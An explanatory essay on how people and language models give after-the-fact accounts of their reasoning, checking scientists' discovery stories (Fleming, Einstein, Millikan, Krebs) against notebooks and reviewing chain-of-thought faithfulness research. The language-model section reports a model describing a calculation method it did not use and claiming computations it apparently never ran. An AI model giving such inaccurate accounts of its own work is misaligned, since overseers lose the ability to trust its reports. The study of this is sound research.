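# Post hoc reconstruction in human and AI accounts of how conclusions were reached

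## What an account of one's own reasoning claims to show

People can usually give an account of how they reached a conclusion, and a language model (a program trained to continue text) will also produce one when asked. Such an account is a process report. Some process reports draw on a memory or other trace of what happened. Others are post hoc reconstructions, which the person or model puts together after the conclusion from what seems likely. The two kinds can read exactly alike, and a reconstruction may happen to be true.

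Scientists, experimental subjects and language models have all given doubtful accounts of how they reached a conclusion. Alexander Fleming traced penicillin to a stray mold on a culture plate he found after a holiday, but according to Blake, in *The Penicillin Myth*, no record from the time confirms this story. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked, among other things, to name a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt the answer "Tide", and on average the word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 percent. When asked for their reasons, the students said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned a word pair, although nearly all of them could recall nearly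 all the pairs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude explained how it had done a sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, while measurements inside the model pointed to a different procedure.

The detergent result applies to the group as a whole. If the word pairs raised the rate from 10 to 20 percent, about half of the students who gave the intended word would have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be the true explanation. Nisbett and Wilson say something close to this when they grant that their subjects may often have been right to name some other influence as more important. But the explanations cannot all be right, since the pairs produced roughly half of those answers and hardly anyone named them.

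### Two questions inside one "why"

Someone who asks "Why do you think so?" may want to know how a conclusion was reached or what justifies it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, quotes the philosophers Sturm and Gigerenzer's wording of the two questions: "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" A good answer to one can be a bad answer to the other. For example, working through a sum by carrying the one proves that the total is correct, even if the person or AI that gave the total reached it another way.

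The usual names for the distinction come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He called thinking as it actually occurs the context of discovery, and reasoning as the thinker presents it to others the context of justification. Actual thinking, he wrote, consists of "vague and fluctuating processes" that skip steps a complete argument would need. The theory of knowledge therefore studies a substitute, a "rational reconstruction", which connects the starting point to the conclusion through defensible steps. His example is a mathematician who finds a theorem in one way and publishes it in another. He did not count it against a reconstruction that nobody had actually thought that way.

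Philosophers still disagree about what the distinction separates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the most common reading separates conceiving a theory from validating it. Aufrecht finds a subtler distinction in Reichenbach's text. On her reading, a reconstruction tidies the thinking and can leave out its detours and the accidents that prompted it, but must preserve the argument's real strengths and faults, including its logical errors. Judging whether the argument is good is a further task.

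The ambiguity of "why" also matters in psychology. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers chose among identical stockings, and position on the table had a large effect on their choice, but they didn't mention it when explaining why they chose a pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people who treat this case as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is about. Whether or not that objection is right, a shopper who answers "why this pair?" with a remark about the knit may be justifying the choice rather than describing how it was made. It would be a mistake to count the remark as a failed description without knowing which the shopper meant to give.

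Scientific papers carry the same ambiguity. In his talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1963), the biologist Peter Medawar argued that it is, because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. He was not accusing scientists of misstating facts or drawing wrong conclusions from them. In the standard format, the author presents results as if they had arrived in an empty mind, and asks what they mean only in the discussion. Medawar blamed a false theory of science, which he traced to John Stuart Mill, in which general truths grow out of unbiased observation. He replied that no observation is unbiased, because what we see depends on what we have seen before, and that no generalization that goes beyond the observations can follow from them with certainty. He called having an idea and proving it "totally separate acts of mind". In his view, scientists first guess at a hypothesis,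 then use it to decide which observations matter and which experiments are worth doing. He wanted the discussion moved to the front of the paper so that readers would see what the scientist expected before they saw the results.

Medawar based his argument on the logic of inquiry and did not compare papers with notebooks. He admitted to some exaggeration and ended by calling his view a hypothesis for later speakers to test.

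Kozlov and Stuart (2024), in *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories*, accept much of the description and defend the practice. Authors change the order of events, and their introductions sometimes supply what Kozlov and Stuart call a "semi-fictional motivation". But experimenters cannot know their results beforehand, and sometimes do not know which experiments they will do. They can identify the gap in knowledge they have filled only once they have the results, so they have to write the framing last. The framing helps readers understand the work, and Kozlov and Stuart find it tolerable as long as the core content stays factual.

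That defense is fair for a reader who only wants to know whether a finding holds, with one exception. On Medawar's account, a hypothesis gains support by passing a test it could have failed. If the author formed the hypothesis after seeing the data but the paper says it came first, the paper describes a test that never took place. In this case the history is part of the justification, so a reader who is misled about when the hypothesis was formed is also misled about how well it is supported.

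### Four claims and four failures

In a process report, the reporter can claim to have used certain information, taken certain steps, taken them in a certain order, and reached the answer because of a certain cause. The causal claim is the most demanding because it implies that without that cause, the answer would have been different, or at least less likely. The students who could recite the word pairs had all the relevant information in memory and still misidentified the cause.

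Omission is the failure to mention a factor or step that mattered. *A Brief History of Lab Notebooks* (Aghayeva) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Opticks* (1704), which presents polished results and leaves out the physical models and the long struggle for precise measurement that fill his research notes. Every account leaves something out, so a reasonable standard is whether the missing item would change a reader's view of how the conclusion was reached. An omission is a lie only if the reporter knows that the item mattered and hides it to mislead. Lack of space, a journal's customs or ignorance can produce the same omission.

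In reordering, an account puts real elements in the wrong sequence. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful, while his looks, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Those who saw the cold version mostly rated these three attributes as irritating and said that disliking them had lowered their opinion of the man. The comparison between the groups suggests the reverse, that his cold manner made them dislike the attributes. Nothing suggests that the students knew this and concealed it. A scientist who presents a hypothesis as if it came before the data does know the true order. Whether that is deceit depends on whether the scientist means readers to take the paper as a history of the research or expects them to recognize the order as a convention.

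The detergent answers are a case of substitution, where a person names one cause but another produced the response. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about an influence judge whether it would plausibly have such an effect, rather than remembering whether it did. Subjects therefore accept a mother's shopping habits as a cause and reject a memorized word pair. People who do this believe their answers, so they are not lying. Nisbett and Wilson concede, though, that subjects in some of their experiments may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, which would be much closer to lying.

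In the most extreme case, invention, an account describes a step that never happened. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but their tools found no evidence of one. Those tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the finding is strong evidence but not proof that the calculation was invented. Anthropic calls this behavior "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for giving an answer without regard to its truth. A liar must also believe the statement is false and want the listener to accept it, and a missing calculation establishes neither.

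A confabulation is a false account given without intent to deceive and without any sign that it is false. It usually involves substitution or invention, but a sincere reordering also counts. Because a lie and a confabulation can be worded identically, showing that a report is false does not establish whether the reporter was honest.

### How a language model produces an account

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time. It computes how probable each possible next piece is given all the text so far, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. The model learns the strategies behind those probabilities by training on large amounts of text; developers do not program them. The strategies are spread over what Anthropic describes as billions of computations for every word. The same procedure produces both an answer and any account of how the model reached it,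 and nothing in the procedure forces the account to match the computation behind the answer.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so an intermediate result in the chain can affect the answer. When a user requests an explanation afterwards, the model is continuing text that already contains the answer, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce that answer, even if it is accurate.

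Psychologists similarly distinguish concurrent reports, which a person gives while reasoning, as in thinking aloud, from retrospective reports, which a person gives after reaching a conclusion. A chain of thought resembles a concurrent report, but only loosely, because the words a model writes are also input for its next step.

A chain of thought that comes before an answer did not necessarily produce it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two routes from a prompt to an answer. In the first, the prompt shapes the written reasoning, which determines the answer. In the second, the prompt affects the answer directly, and the written reasoning, however plausible, plays no part. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after their answer was fixed. It also cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard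 the chain as an "externalized computational state" rather than as something that communicates information. If they are right, a chain could be indispensable to the model and still be a poor description for a human reader, as someone else's scratch paper often is.

### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated account matches the factors and steps that produced the answer. It is separate from correctness. If a model follows its written steps exactly but reaches a wrong answer because one of them contains a mistake, its account is still faithful.

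Turning the definition into a measurement is harder. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts two methods. The first is to check whether the problem, the written step and the solution agree with one another. For the problem 3 × 4 + 2, the step "12 + 2" and the solution 14 agree, but they would also agree if the model had reached 14 first and then written a step to match. The stricter method is to intervene by replacing the step with "15 + 2". A model that relies on its written step will then give 17, while one that goes straight from the problem to the solution will still give 14.

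*Position* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers write a new version of the prompt that changes the factors the model cited as decisive in its chain of thought, then check whether its behavior changes as its stated reasons imply. These methods test different parts of the definition, and their results can differ. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison by Parcalabescu and Frank in which faithfulness measures gave different results on the same data. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

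Reading the account closely is a poor substitute for any of these tests. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) points out that a reader can judge an explanation's coherence from the text alone, but must compare it with outside facts to find out whether the stated mechanism is the real one. In his experiments on two computing tasks, language models gave coherent explanations whether or not they had the mechanism right. Those explanations concerned compilers and training settings, not the models' own reasoning, but coherence seems unlikely to be a better guide to a process the reader cannot observe.

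### How much a report counts as evidence

A reader who has only the report needs to ask how likely that same report would have been if the claimed process had never taken place. The likelihood ratio puts the question in a usable form. It is the probability of the report if the claimed process occurred, divided by the probability of the report if it did not:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{the claimed process occurred})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{the claimed process did not occur})}$$

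The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claimed process occurred, divided by its probability if the process did not occur. A ratio well above 1 makes the report good evidence for the process. A ratio of 1 should not change the reader's opinion, and a ratio below 1 makes the report evidence against the process. The reader's prior odds are multiplied by this ratio, so a report of a very unlikely process needs a high ratio to become credible.

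Nisbett and Wilson hold that people's accounts of their own thinking are sometimes correct, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one. But someone who simply names the plausible cause would give the same account whether or not that cause was the real one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so even an accurate account provides almost no evidence of how the person reached the conclusion.

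To estimate the ratio, we need to know how such reports compare with the truth when it is available from another source, so every check on a process report compares it with independent evidence. For a scientist, that evidence is often a record made during the work, such as a notebook, tape, draft, registered plan or log. Experimenters can also supply the evidence themselves by planting a cause and checking whether and how the account mentions it. With a language model, they can also alter the written reasoning or measure the computation directly.

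## Checking scientists' discovery stories against their notebooks

To check a scientist's story of a discovery, a historian needs to know when the scientist gave the account and when someone made the record, which may be decades apart. The historian then lists the steps in both the account and the record, in order, and looks for an explanation of every difference. The scientist may have misremembered or tidied the story for publication, the notebook may have gaps, or the historian may have misread it.

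In *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, the historian of science Holmes describes checking the discovery stories of living scientists, whom he could question about their own notebooks. He says the historian must know everything the scientist has already written, because scientists tend to answer questions by repeating it. Repeated tellings of the same story count as only one piece of evidence. Historians usually trust a document from the time over a memory that conflicts with it. Holmes came to doubt this rule, because documents also need interpretation, and a memory with some wrong details can still preserve what the event was like.

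### Fleming's culture plate

Fleming's story of the mold has several parts, and they do not all date from the same time. Blake traces them to these sources:

| Part of the story | Source | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Mold got onto a plate of bacteria, and the colonies near it dissolved | Fleming's 1929 paper | Researchers who put mold or penicillin on fully grown colonies saw no such effect |
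| Fleming found the plate on 3 September 1928, after his holiday | Recollections from years later | His first notebook entry on penicillin, dated 30 October 1928 |
| The plate pictured in the 1929 paper is the original one | Fleming's 1944 paper, and his colleagues' recollections | The 1929 caption, "Photograph of a culture-plate" |
| The mold spore came in through the window | Fleming's remark to a writer in 1945 | The 1929 paper gives no source for the spore, and in a 1946 speech Fleming said he did not know where it came from |

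The October entry describes a deliberate experiment, not an accident. Fleming had put a mold spore on a plate, let it grow into a large colony, and then added several kinds of bacteria near it. He recorded that staphylococci, the bacteria in the famous story, could not grow close to the mold. Nobody would set up this experiment without already having the mold and some reason to test it. Something had therefore happened before 30 October that Fleming did not write down, but the entry does not show what it was.

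The biology of penicillin is a bigger problem for Fleming's story than the missing notebook entries. Penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from building their cell walls as they grow, and a colony large enough to see consists mostly of adult or dead cells. In 1944 Margaret Jennings, a penicillin researcher, spread purified penicillin over grown colonies of staphylococci and saw no change. The pathologist W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals directly onto colonies in 1965, with the same result. If the mold grows first and the bacteria arrive later, the plate looks just like Fleming's photograph, but no trained bacteriologist would knowingly start an experiment on a moldy plate. These trials test whether the steps could have happened in the order Fleming gave, which a notebook cannot do.

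Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had worked in Fleming's department, offered a solution in 1970. He suggested that the mold and the bacteria reached the plate at about the same time, and that Fleming left it on the bench instead of incubating it. In a cool room the mold would grow while the bacteria barely did, so it would produce penicillin before the colonies formed. Hare tried this, and after five days he had a plate almost identical to the one in the photograph. The method worked reliably if the temperature stayed below 20°C for four or five days. He then looked up the London weather for 1928. A heat wave had ended on 27 July, and over the next nine days, when Fleming was going on holiday, the temperature rose above 20°C only twice.

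The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein started from the two-month gap instead. Fleming had earlier discovered lysozyme, an enzyme that dissolves some bacteria, and his team had spent years looking for it in everything from tears to snail slime. In Root-Bernstein's 1989 reconstruction, Fleming tested the mold as one more possible source of lysozyme and got a weak result that was not worth writing down. On 30 October he saw that the mold also stopped bacteria that lysozyme does not harm, and only then realized he had found something new. In this account, he made the photographed plate later, as an illustration. This would also explain why he thought the mold had dissolved grown colonies, since lysozyme can do that.

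In Hare's account, Fleming correctly reported what he saw and left out the temperature and the timing because he did not know they mattered. Root-Bernstein proposes instead that Fleming and his colleagues substituted a later plate for the one that started the work. Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's version because Hare's depends on a string of unlikely events. That would be a weak objection on its own, because mold was always getting onto culture plates and nobody else had discovered penicillin that way, so any true account has to include something rare. Hare made the same point, writing that if ordinary contamination were enough, someone would probably have found penicillin "while Fleming was still a child". In Root-Bernstein's account, the rare thing is Fleming's habit of testing whatever turned up. Neither man claimed to have proved his version, and the surviving evidence is not enough to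 decide between them.

In the 1944 paper, Fleming warned that after fifteen years it was "very difficult to say just what processes of thought were involved". But he gave no such warning when he stated in the same paper that a well-grown colony had faded to a shadow. Later experiments contradict that part of his account.

Vagueness about dates does not make the traditional story fiction, because people often remember an event and forget the day. Hare thought that Fleming cared more about doing experiments than recording them. If he was right, two months without an entry are about as likely whether or not Fleming found a plate on 3 September. Root-Bernstein objects that the photographed plate still exists, so Fleming must have preserved it soon after it formed, and it would be odd to do that without making a note. Fleming's research scholar Merlyn Pryce also remembered him as someone who acted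 at once on anything unusual. Even so, the date remains defensible because no record contradicts it. This defense does not extend to the order in which the mold and bacteria grew, or to the open window, which Fleming affirmed in one speech in 1946 and left out of another in which he said he did not know the mold's source.

### Einstein's field equations

Albert Einstein published the field equations of general relativity in their final form on 25 November 1915. They relate the curvature of spacetime to the energy and momentum of whatever is in it. In 1954 he wrote to the physicist Louis de Broglie that the equations "could only be found by a purely formal principle", by which he meant general covariance, the requirement that the equations keep their form whatever coordinates one uses. Historians can compare this claim with his private Zurich notebook from 1912 and 1913, and with his papers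 and letters up to the end of 1915.

Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, distinguish two strategies that Einstein used. In the mathematical strategy, he chose equations for their mathematical form and then tried to make physical sense of them. In the physical strategy, he modeled the equations on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and required from the start that they conserve energy and momentum and agree with Newton's theory when gravity is weak.

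Historians agree that Einstein tried the mathematical strategy first. On one page of the notebook, below the name of his friend the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, he wrote an expression from the mathematics of curved spaces and labeled part of it the "probable gravitation tensor". He could not reconcile it with the physics, so he changed strategy, and in 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations that were not generally covariant. On 4 November 1915 he gave those up and returned to the expression in the notebook. He made two corrections over the next three weeks and reached the final equations.

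The disagreement is about what led Einstein back. On the older reading, he reversed his 1913 decision, stopped trusting the physical strategy and followed the mathematics. Janssen and Renn quote the clearest version of this reading, from a 2000 paper by the philosopher of science John Norton, and concede that Einstein's own statements nearly always fit it. In March 1914, for instance, he told his friend Michele Besso that the mathematical theory had only been an obstacle and that he had taken too long to find "the obvious" route. In December 1915 he told Besso that "the obvious", by which he now meant the mathematical route, had been correct this time.

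Janssen and Renn think that the physical strategy took him most of the way. They start from a remark in the first November paper, where Einstein called his earlier definition of the gravitational field "a fateful prejudice". Later that month he wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that changing the definition had been "the key to [the] solution". In 1914 he had derived his field equations from a single expression, known as a Lagrangian:

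$$L = g^{\mu\nu}\,\Gamma^{\alpha}_{\beta\mu}\,\Gamma^{\beta}_{\alpha\nu}$$

Here $g$ is the metric, which fixes distances and times in spacetime, and $\Gamma$ is the gravitational field. Apart from an overall sign, the Lagrangian of the first November paper has the same form. What changed is the definition of $\Gamma$. In matching notation, with $\partial_\mu$ for the rate of change along coordinate $\mu$, the two definitions are:

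$$\text{1914:}\quad \Gamma^{\alpha}_{\beta\mu} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^{\alpha\rho}\,\partial_\mu g_{\rho\beta}$$

$$\text{1915:}\quad \Gamma^{\alpha}_{\beta\mu} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^{\alpha\rho}\left(\partial_\mu g_{\rho\beta} + \partial_\beta g_{\rho\mu} - \partial_\rho g_{\beta\mu}\right)$$

The old definition is the first of the three terms in the new one. With the new definition and a modest restriction on the coordinates, the 1914 method yields exactly the expression Einstein had abandoned in the notebook. He could therefore have reached it by changing one part of a theory he had built on physical grounds, and then recognized it as the expression that came from well-established mathematics.

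This reading also explains why the equations of 4 November were not yet generally covariant, which Einstein himself did not explain. If general covariance had been his guide, one would expect him to have gone straight to generally covariant equations, whereas working from the Lagrangian would have led him to the restricted version first.

Janssen and Renn call their case "strong but largely circumstantial". Part of it depends on how to translate a German verb in the November paper, *gelangte zurück*. Norton translated it in 2000 as Einstein "went back" to the demand for broader covariance, which suggests a change of plan, while Janssen and Renn prefer "was led back", which suggests that he was continuing with the same approach. In a later Physics Today article (2015), they acknowledge that no conclusive evidence shows whether the new definition or the return to the mathematics came first.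 They add that Einstein needed both, since he relied on the mathematics to ensure broad covariance and on the Lagrangian to ensure that the equations conserved energy and momentum.

Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, discusses their proposal and takes a different view of Einstein's honesty and accuracy. He sees no reason to doubt that covariance seemed as important to Einstein as Einstein said, but he argues that the account obscures the other demands that limited Einstein's choices. Einstein gave up broad covariance in 1913 when it got in the way, but he never gave up the conservation of energy and momentum or the agreement with Newton. Norton finds the same pattern in the principle of equivalence, the idea that a uniform gravitational field and a uniform acceleration have the same physical effects. Einstein always named it as the foundation of the theory, yet he weakened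 it in 1912 and adopted equations in 1913 that contradicted it.

Norton thinks Einstein's account is sincere but omits important causes. Janssen and Renn think it also treats the wrong cause as the main one. The 1954 claim is wrong on either view. Einstein had the formal principle in 1912, and it led him to equations very close to the right ones, which he then rejected, so the principle alone cannot explain what changed by November 1915.

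Einstein was already telling the tidier story on 4 November 1915, within weeks of the work and about forty years before his letter to de Broglie. He introduced the new equations through the mathematics and called them "a real triumph" of its methods. Janssen and Renn suggest that he chose the mathematical argument because it was simpler and more convincing. He had also used the Lagrangian a year earlier in a proof that turned out to be wrong, and readers might have remembered that. They think he then came to believe his own presentation, which later suited his search for a unified theory. A historian who looked only at the 1954 letter would blame too much of the error on the passage of time, so it helps to find the earliest version of a story as well as the most famous one.

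### Millikan's oil drops

The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they moved between electrified plates. In his 1913 paper, he gave results for 58 drops and stated that they were "not a selected group" but "all of the drops experimented on during 60 consecutive days". He repeated this in a 1917 book and added, "no single drop being omitted". He was making a claim about how he did the research, namely that he had not picked out the drops that suited him.

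The historian Gerald Holton studied Millikan's notebooks in the 1970s and found that Millikan had left drops out of his paper. The 58 published drops come from a stretch of 63 days, for which the notebooks contain about 100 drops. Millikan broke off the measurements on about 25 of these, so he left out about 17 of the roughly 75 complete sets. SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* counts 175 drops in the notebooks, of which 58 is a third, but that comparison is too harsh because the notebooks cover a longer period than Millikan's statement does.

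The Online Ethics Center's *The Millikan Case* concludes that Millikan chose which drops to include and only sometimes mentioned doing so. The physicist David Goodstein's *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2001) calls the accusations against him, including fraud, "unreasonably harsh". Millikan could have had good reasons to exclude a drop. For example, air molecules jostle very small drops, and very large ones fall too fast to time well. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin reanalyzed the data and found that putting the excluded drops back hardly changes the value of the charge but makes the result less precise.

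These points defend the measurement well, but they do not make the statement true. Millikan studied more drops than he published, whether one counts 175, 100 or 75. He wrote the statement while the work was recent and had the notebooks to check it against, so faulty memory is a poor excuse and the statement does not count as a confabulation. He may have meant something narrower than he wrote, such as all the drops that met his standards, but the drop counts alone cannot show what he intended.

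The false statement also matters to someone who cares only about the physics. Agreement among all the drops in an unselected group is better evidence than the same agreement among drops that the experimenter picked. Franklin's reanalysis shows that the conclusion holds, but a reader in 1913 could not have known that.

### Memories that the record supports

Holmes reports that a large part of what scientists told him proved "remarkably accurate" when he compared it with the records, a better result than the cases of Fleming, Einstein and Millikan might suggest. He does not give a count, and the two examples he works through in detail are mixed.

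The first is Hans Krebs, who discovered the ornithine cycle, the series of reactions by which the body makes urea. Krebs wrote in 1973 that he made the crucial finding while measuring how fast urea formed under many different conditions. The rate became exceptionally high when he added the amino acid ornithine together with ammonium. Five years later he recovered the laboratory notebook from his former assistant's widow, and he and Holmes went through it together. They found the experiment among others in which Krebs had tested different substances, and he immediately recognized it as the striking one.

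Krebs's reason for trying ornithine was harder to confirm. He said he had no particular idea in mind and had tested whatever he could get. But Holmes noticed that most of the earlier experiments used a few common substances, and that each seemed to have an idea behind it. He also found in the supplier's 1932 catalogue that ornithine was one of its most expensive amino acids, an unlikely purchase for a laboratory with a tight budget. Holmes therefore conjectured that Krebs had briefly suspected that one of urea's two nitrogen atoms came directly from an amino acid. Ornithine, which has an additional nitrogen group, would then have been a natural choice.

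Krebs read this, thought about it repeatedly, and wrote to Holmes in 1980 that he still believed his own version. Holmes left the question open, since Krebs might have had a small sample at hand for some reason that everyone had forgotten. Holmes's conjecture was also a reconstruction from what seemed likely. He had a catalogue and a notebook to work from, but a historian can still attribute a plausible motive to someone who never had it, just as people can to themselves.

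Holmes's second example is the biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1957 he and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria in a heavy form of nitrogen, switched them to the ordinary form, and spun their DNA in a centrifuge so that heavier and lighter molecules settled in separate bands. The pattern showed how DNA copies itself. Their 1958 paper contains only successful runs. In a 1965 memoir they wrote that the second and third experiments had worked so well that they "renumbered them 1 and 2".

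In 1987 Meselson told Holmes about the real first experiment. Against Stahl's advice, he had run it in both directions at once, from heavy nitrogen to light and from light to heavy, and had mixed up the tubes. He remembered seeing three sharp bands on the film, realizing that the question was settled, and running across the street to a party to tell people. The notebook had disappeared, but in 1992 Meselson found the centrifuge log and the films. The log shows a run of the same kind from 15 to 20 October 1957, just before the runs that match the published series. None of the films from it has three bands. When Holmes pointed this out, Meselson wondered whether he had dreamt the three bands.

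Holmes suggested that Meselson had expected three bands and seen two, and had later swapped the expectation and the result. Meselson persuaded him that this could not be right. They then spent more than three hours with the documents and could not produce a version that fitted everything, although they agreed that the films contain the first signs that the experiment would work. The log does confirm Meselson's main point, that there was an earlier, flawed attempt, and his recollection of it gives a fuller history than the paper does.

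Einstein's notebook confirms part of his account more clearly. In the first November paper he wrote that he and Grossmann had come very close to the solution three years earlier, and the notebook page with Grossmann's name on it shows that they had. He still had the notebook, so he may not have relied on memory alone. Historians still argue over the sentence in the same paragraph about being led, or going, back to covariance, so an account can describe a step accurately and still give a doubtful cause for it.

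The same is true of Krebs, whose notebook records the experiment but not his reason for it. Scientists may remember what they did better than why they did it, but the apparent difference may be due as much to notebooks as to memory. Scientists write down what they did far more often than why, so a historian can seldom confirm a correct memory of a reason. Holmes's own experience as an interviewee suggests that memory does play a part. When a colleague asked about his early career, he could tell a few well-practiced stories but could not place any remembered event in one whole year of graduate school. The colleague then suggested a plausible reason why he had taken up a certain subject, and Holmes could not tell whether it was true.

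### What notebooks leave out

Notebook entries can also be written later than they appear to have been. The physicist Michael Faraday kept a laboratory diary for 42 years and recorded about 30,000 experiments, including failures. According to Aghayeva, the handwriting is very neat, with few corrections and no chemical stains, so he probably wrote many of the entries some time after the experiment. He told his students not to delay their notes, because it is hard to remember the order of events at the end of the day. Such delays are minor compared with Fleming's fifteen years, but they make some entries retrospective reports too.

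In his online guide to Einstein's notebook, Norton points out that the derivation of the 1913 equations fills two unusually tidy facing pages. He suspects that Einstein copied it in from elsewhere once he knew the result. If so, the pages may not show how Einstein first reached the equations.

Other records are missing or contain little about the scientist's thinking. Aghayeva reports that Isaac Newton seems to have thrown away most of his raw measurements after writing up a study. James Joule, who studied heat and energy, wrote his entries while he was measuring, but they are mostly numbers and contain little about how he designed the experiments. When the physiologist Ivan Pavlov became head of a large laboratory, he told his assistants to write down procedures, measurements and the dogs' behavior, and to leave the interpretation to him. For years he kept no notebook of his own and relied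 on memory. Even a complete set of the laboratory's notebooks would therefore show what happened to each dog but little of what Pavlov was thinking.

Even a complete notebook page may be open to more than one interpretation. The specialists who edited the Zurich notebook disagree about an equation that Einstein used to simplify his expression. Most of them think he built it into the theory as a permanent restriction, but Norton thinks Einstein was only choosing convenient coordinates, as a physicist would today.

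These limits affect some claims more than others. A dated entry is strong evidence that a step had taken place by that date, unless the scientist added it later. A missing entry is harder to interpret because it depends on the scientist's note-keeping habits. Faraday recorded even his failures, so the absence of an experiment from his diary would be a reason to doubt that he did it. A similar gap in Fleming's notes would be much weaker evidence. Notebooks usually offer only indirect evidence of what caused an idea, such as the price of ornithine or the form of a Lagrangian.

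Researchers also cannot estimate from famous cases how often scientists misreport their discoveries. Historians examined Fleming and Millikan closely because the discoveries were important and something in the accounts looked wrong, and few people write articles about ordinary recollections that turn out to be correct. Selection can work in the other direction too, since the scientists who gave Holmes long interviews and helped him find their records may have been unusually careful or candid. There is no obvious way to count misreports either, because Einstein's paragraph contains both a confirmed claim and a disputed one, and the question about Krebs has no answer. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose the accounts before knowing whether they were accurate, and would need a record that did not depend on what the scientist thought worth writing down, such as the psychologist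 Kevin Dunbar's tapes of laboratory meetings.

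## Counting the differences between accounts and records

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He chose research projects that had just started or were about to start, so neither he nor the scientists knew which projects would lead to a discovery. This avoids the selection problem with famous cases.

Dunbar spent the first four months observing the laboratories, interviewing people and reading their grant proposals and draft papers to find out where new ideas came from. Many came up at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one scientist presented recent results and the others questioned the results, suggested experiments and offered other interpretations. The scientists reasoned aloud to each other at these meetings, so Dunbar could record their reasoning without asking them to do anything unusual.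 Before a meeting, he interviewed the presenter about their hypotheses, what they thought the data meant and what they planned to do. He then taped the meeting and interviewed the presenter again to see what had changed. By the end of the year he had data on 19 projects.

A tape misses anything a scientist thinks but does not say, and people may talk differently when someone is recording them. But Dunbar found that the meetings gave a more complete record of how ideas developed than interviews, notebooks or papers did.

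### Analogies that the scientists forgot

In some well-known discovery stories, scientists use analogies with things remote from their science, as when Ernest Rutherford models the atom on the solar system or August Kekulé uses an image of a snake to work out the ring structure of benzene. Dunbar asked whether working scientists use such analogies. Two coders went through 16 meetings, four from each laboratory, and counted every case where a scientist used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another.

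They found 99 analogies. Of these, 40 stayed within a single organism, 57 compared one organism with another, and only 2 came from outside biology. Scientists used both of those 2 to explain something to colleagues. In one, a scientist compared a chance result from the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, to a monkey typing Shakespeare. None of the 23 analogies that helped to form a hypothesis came from outside biology.

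When Dunbar interviewed the scientists after the meetings, they rarely remembered the analogies. He does not say how many they remembered, so the figure of 99 counts only the analogies they used. Dunbar's short conference paper *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (1997) adds that scientists had forgotten key parts of their reasoning as little as two days after a meeting or a discovery. They were very surprised when they saw the transcripts, which suggests they had not noticed any gap in their memories.

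Dunbar compares the forgotten analogies to scaffolding, which is removed once the building stands. He suggests that scientists may add the more remote analogies later, to explain a finished idea to an audience, and he cites historians who argue that the solar system and the snake played no part in the original discoveries. His tapes cannot settle those cases. Molecular biologists can search a database for genes with a similar sequence, and 31 of the 57 analogies between organisms came from this kind of similarity. Kekulé had no such tool and may have had to use more distant analogies.

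### The discovery caught on tape

One of the discoveries in Dunbar's study happened during a meeting he was taping. He disguised the diseases and mechanisms to keep the laboratory anonymous, but tried to preserve the essential course of the reasoning.

A postdoctoral researcher was studying two autoimmune diseases in hamsters. Immune cells called B-cells attack the heart in one disease and the joints in the other, though they cannot normally enter either place. Everyone in the laboratory had assumed that each type of B-cell was attracted to its own organ and started the disease once it arrived, so that a single mechanism explained both steps. But the researcher found both types of cell in both the heart and the joints.

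The director of the laboratory asked how this had happened, and the researcher said he did not know. The director then asked, more narrowly, what the two types of cell had in common that let them into the heart. The researcher thought of experiments by a colleague in the laboratory and inferred that both types carried the same chemical modification. The director and the other researchers used this to explain the result, but the explanation did not cover some other findings, so they split the mechanism in two, one that lets a cell into an organ and another that starts the disease. A colleague then drew an analogy with the human form of the disease, and the group adjusted the model to fit that as well. They then realized what they had done, and everyone shouted in excitement.

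One week later, and again after one month, three months and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the analogies from the discussion or that the group had done the reasoning together.

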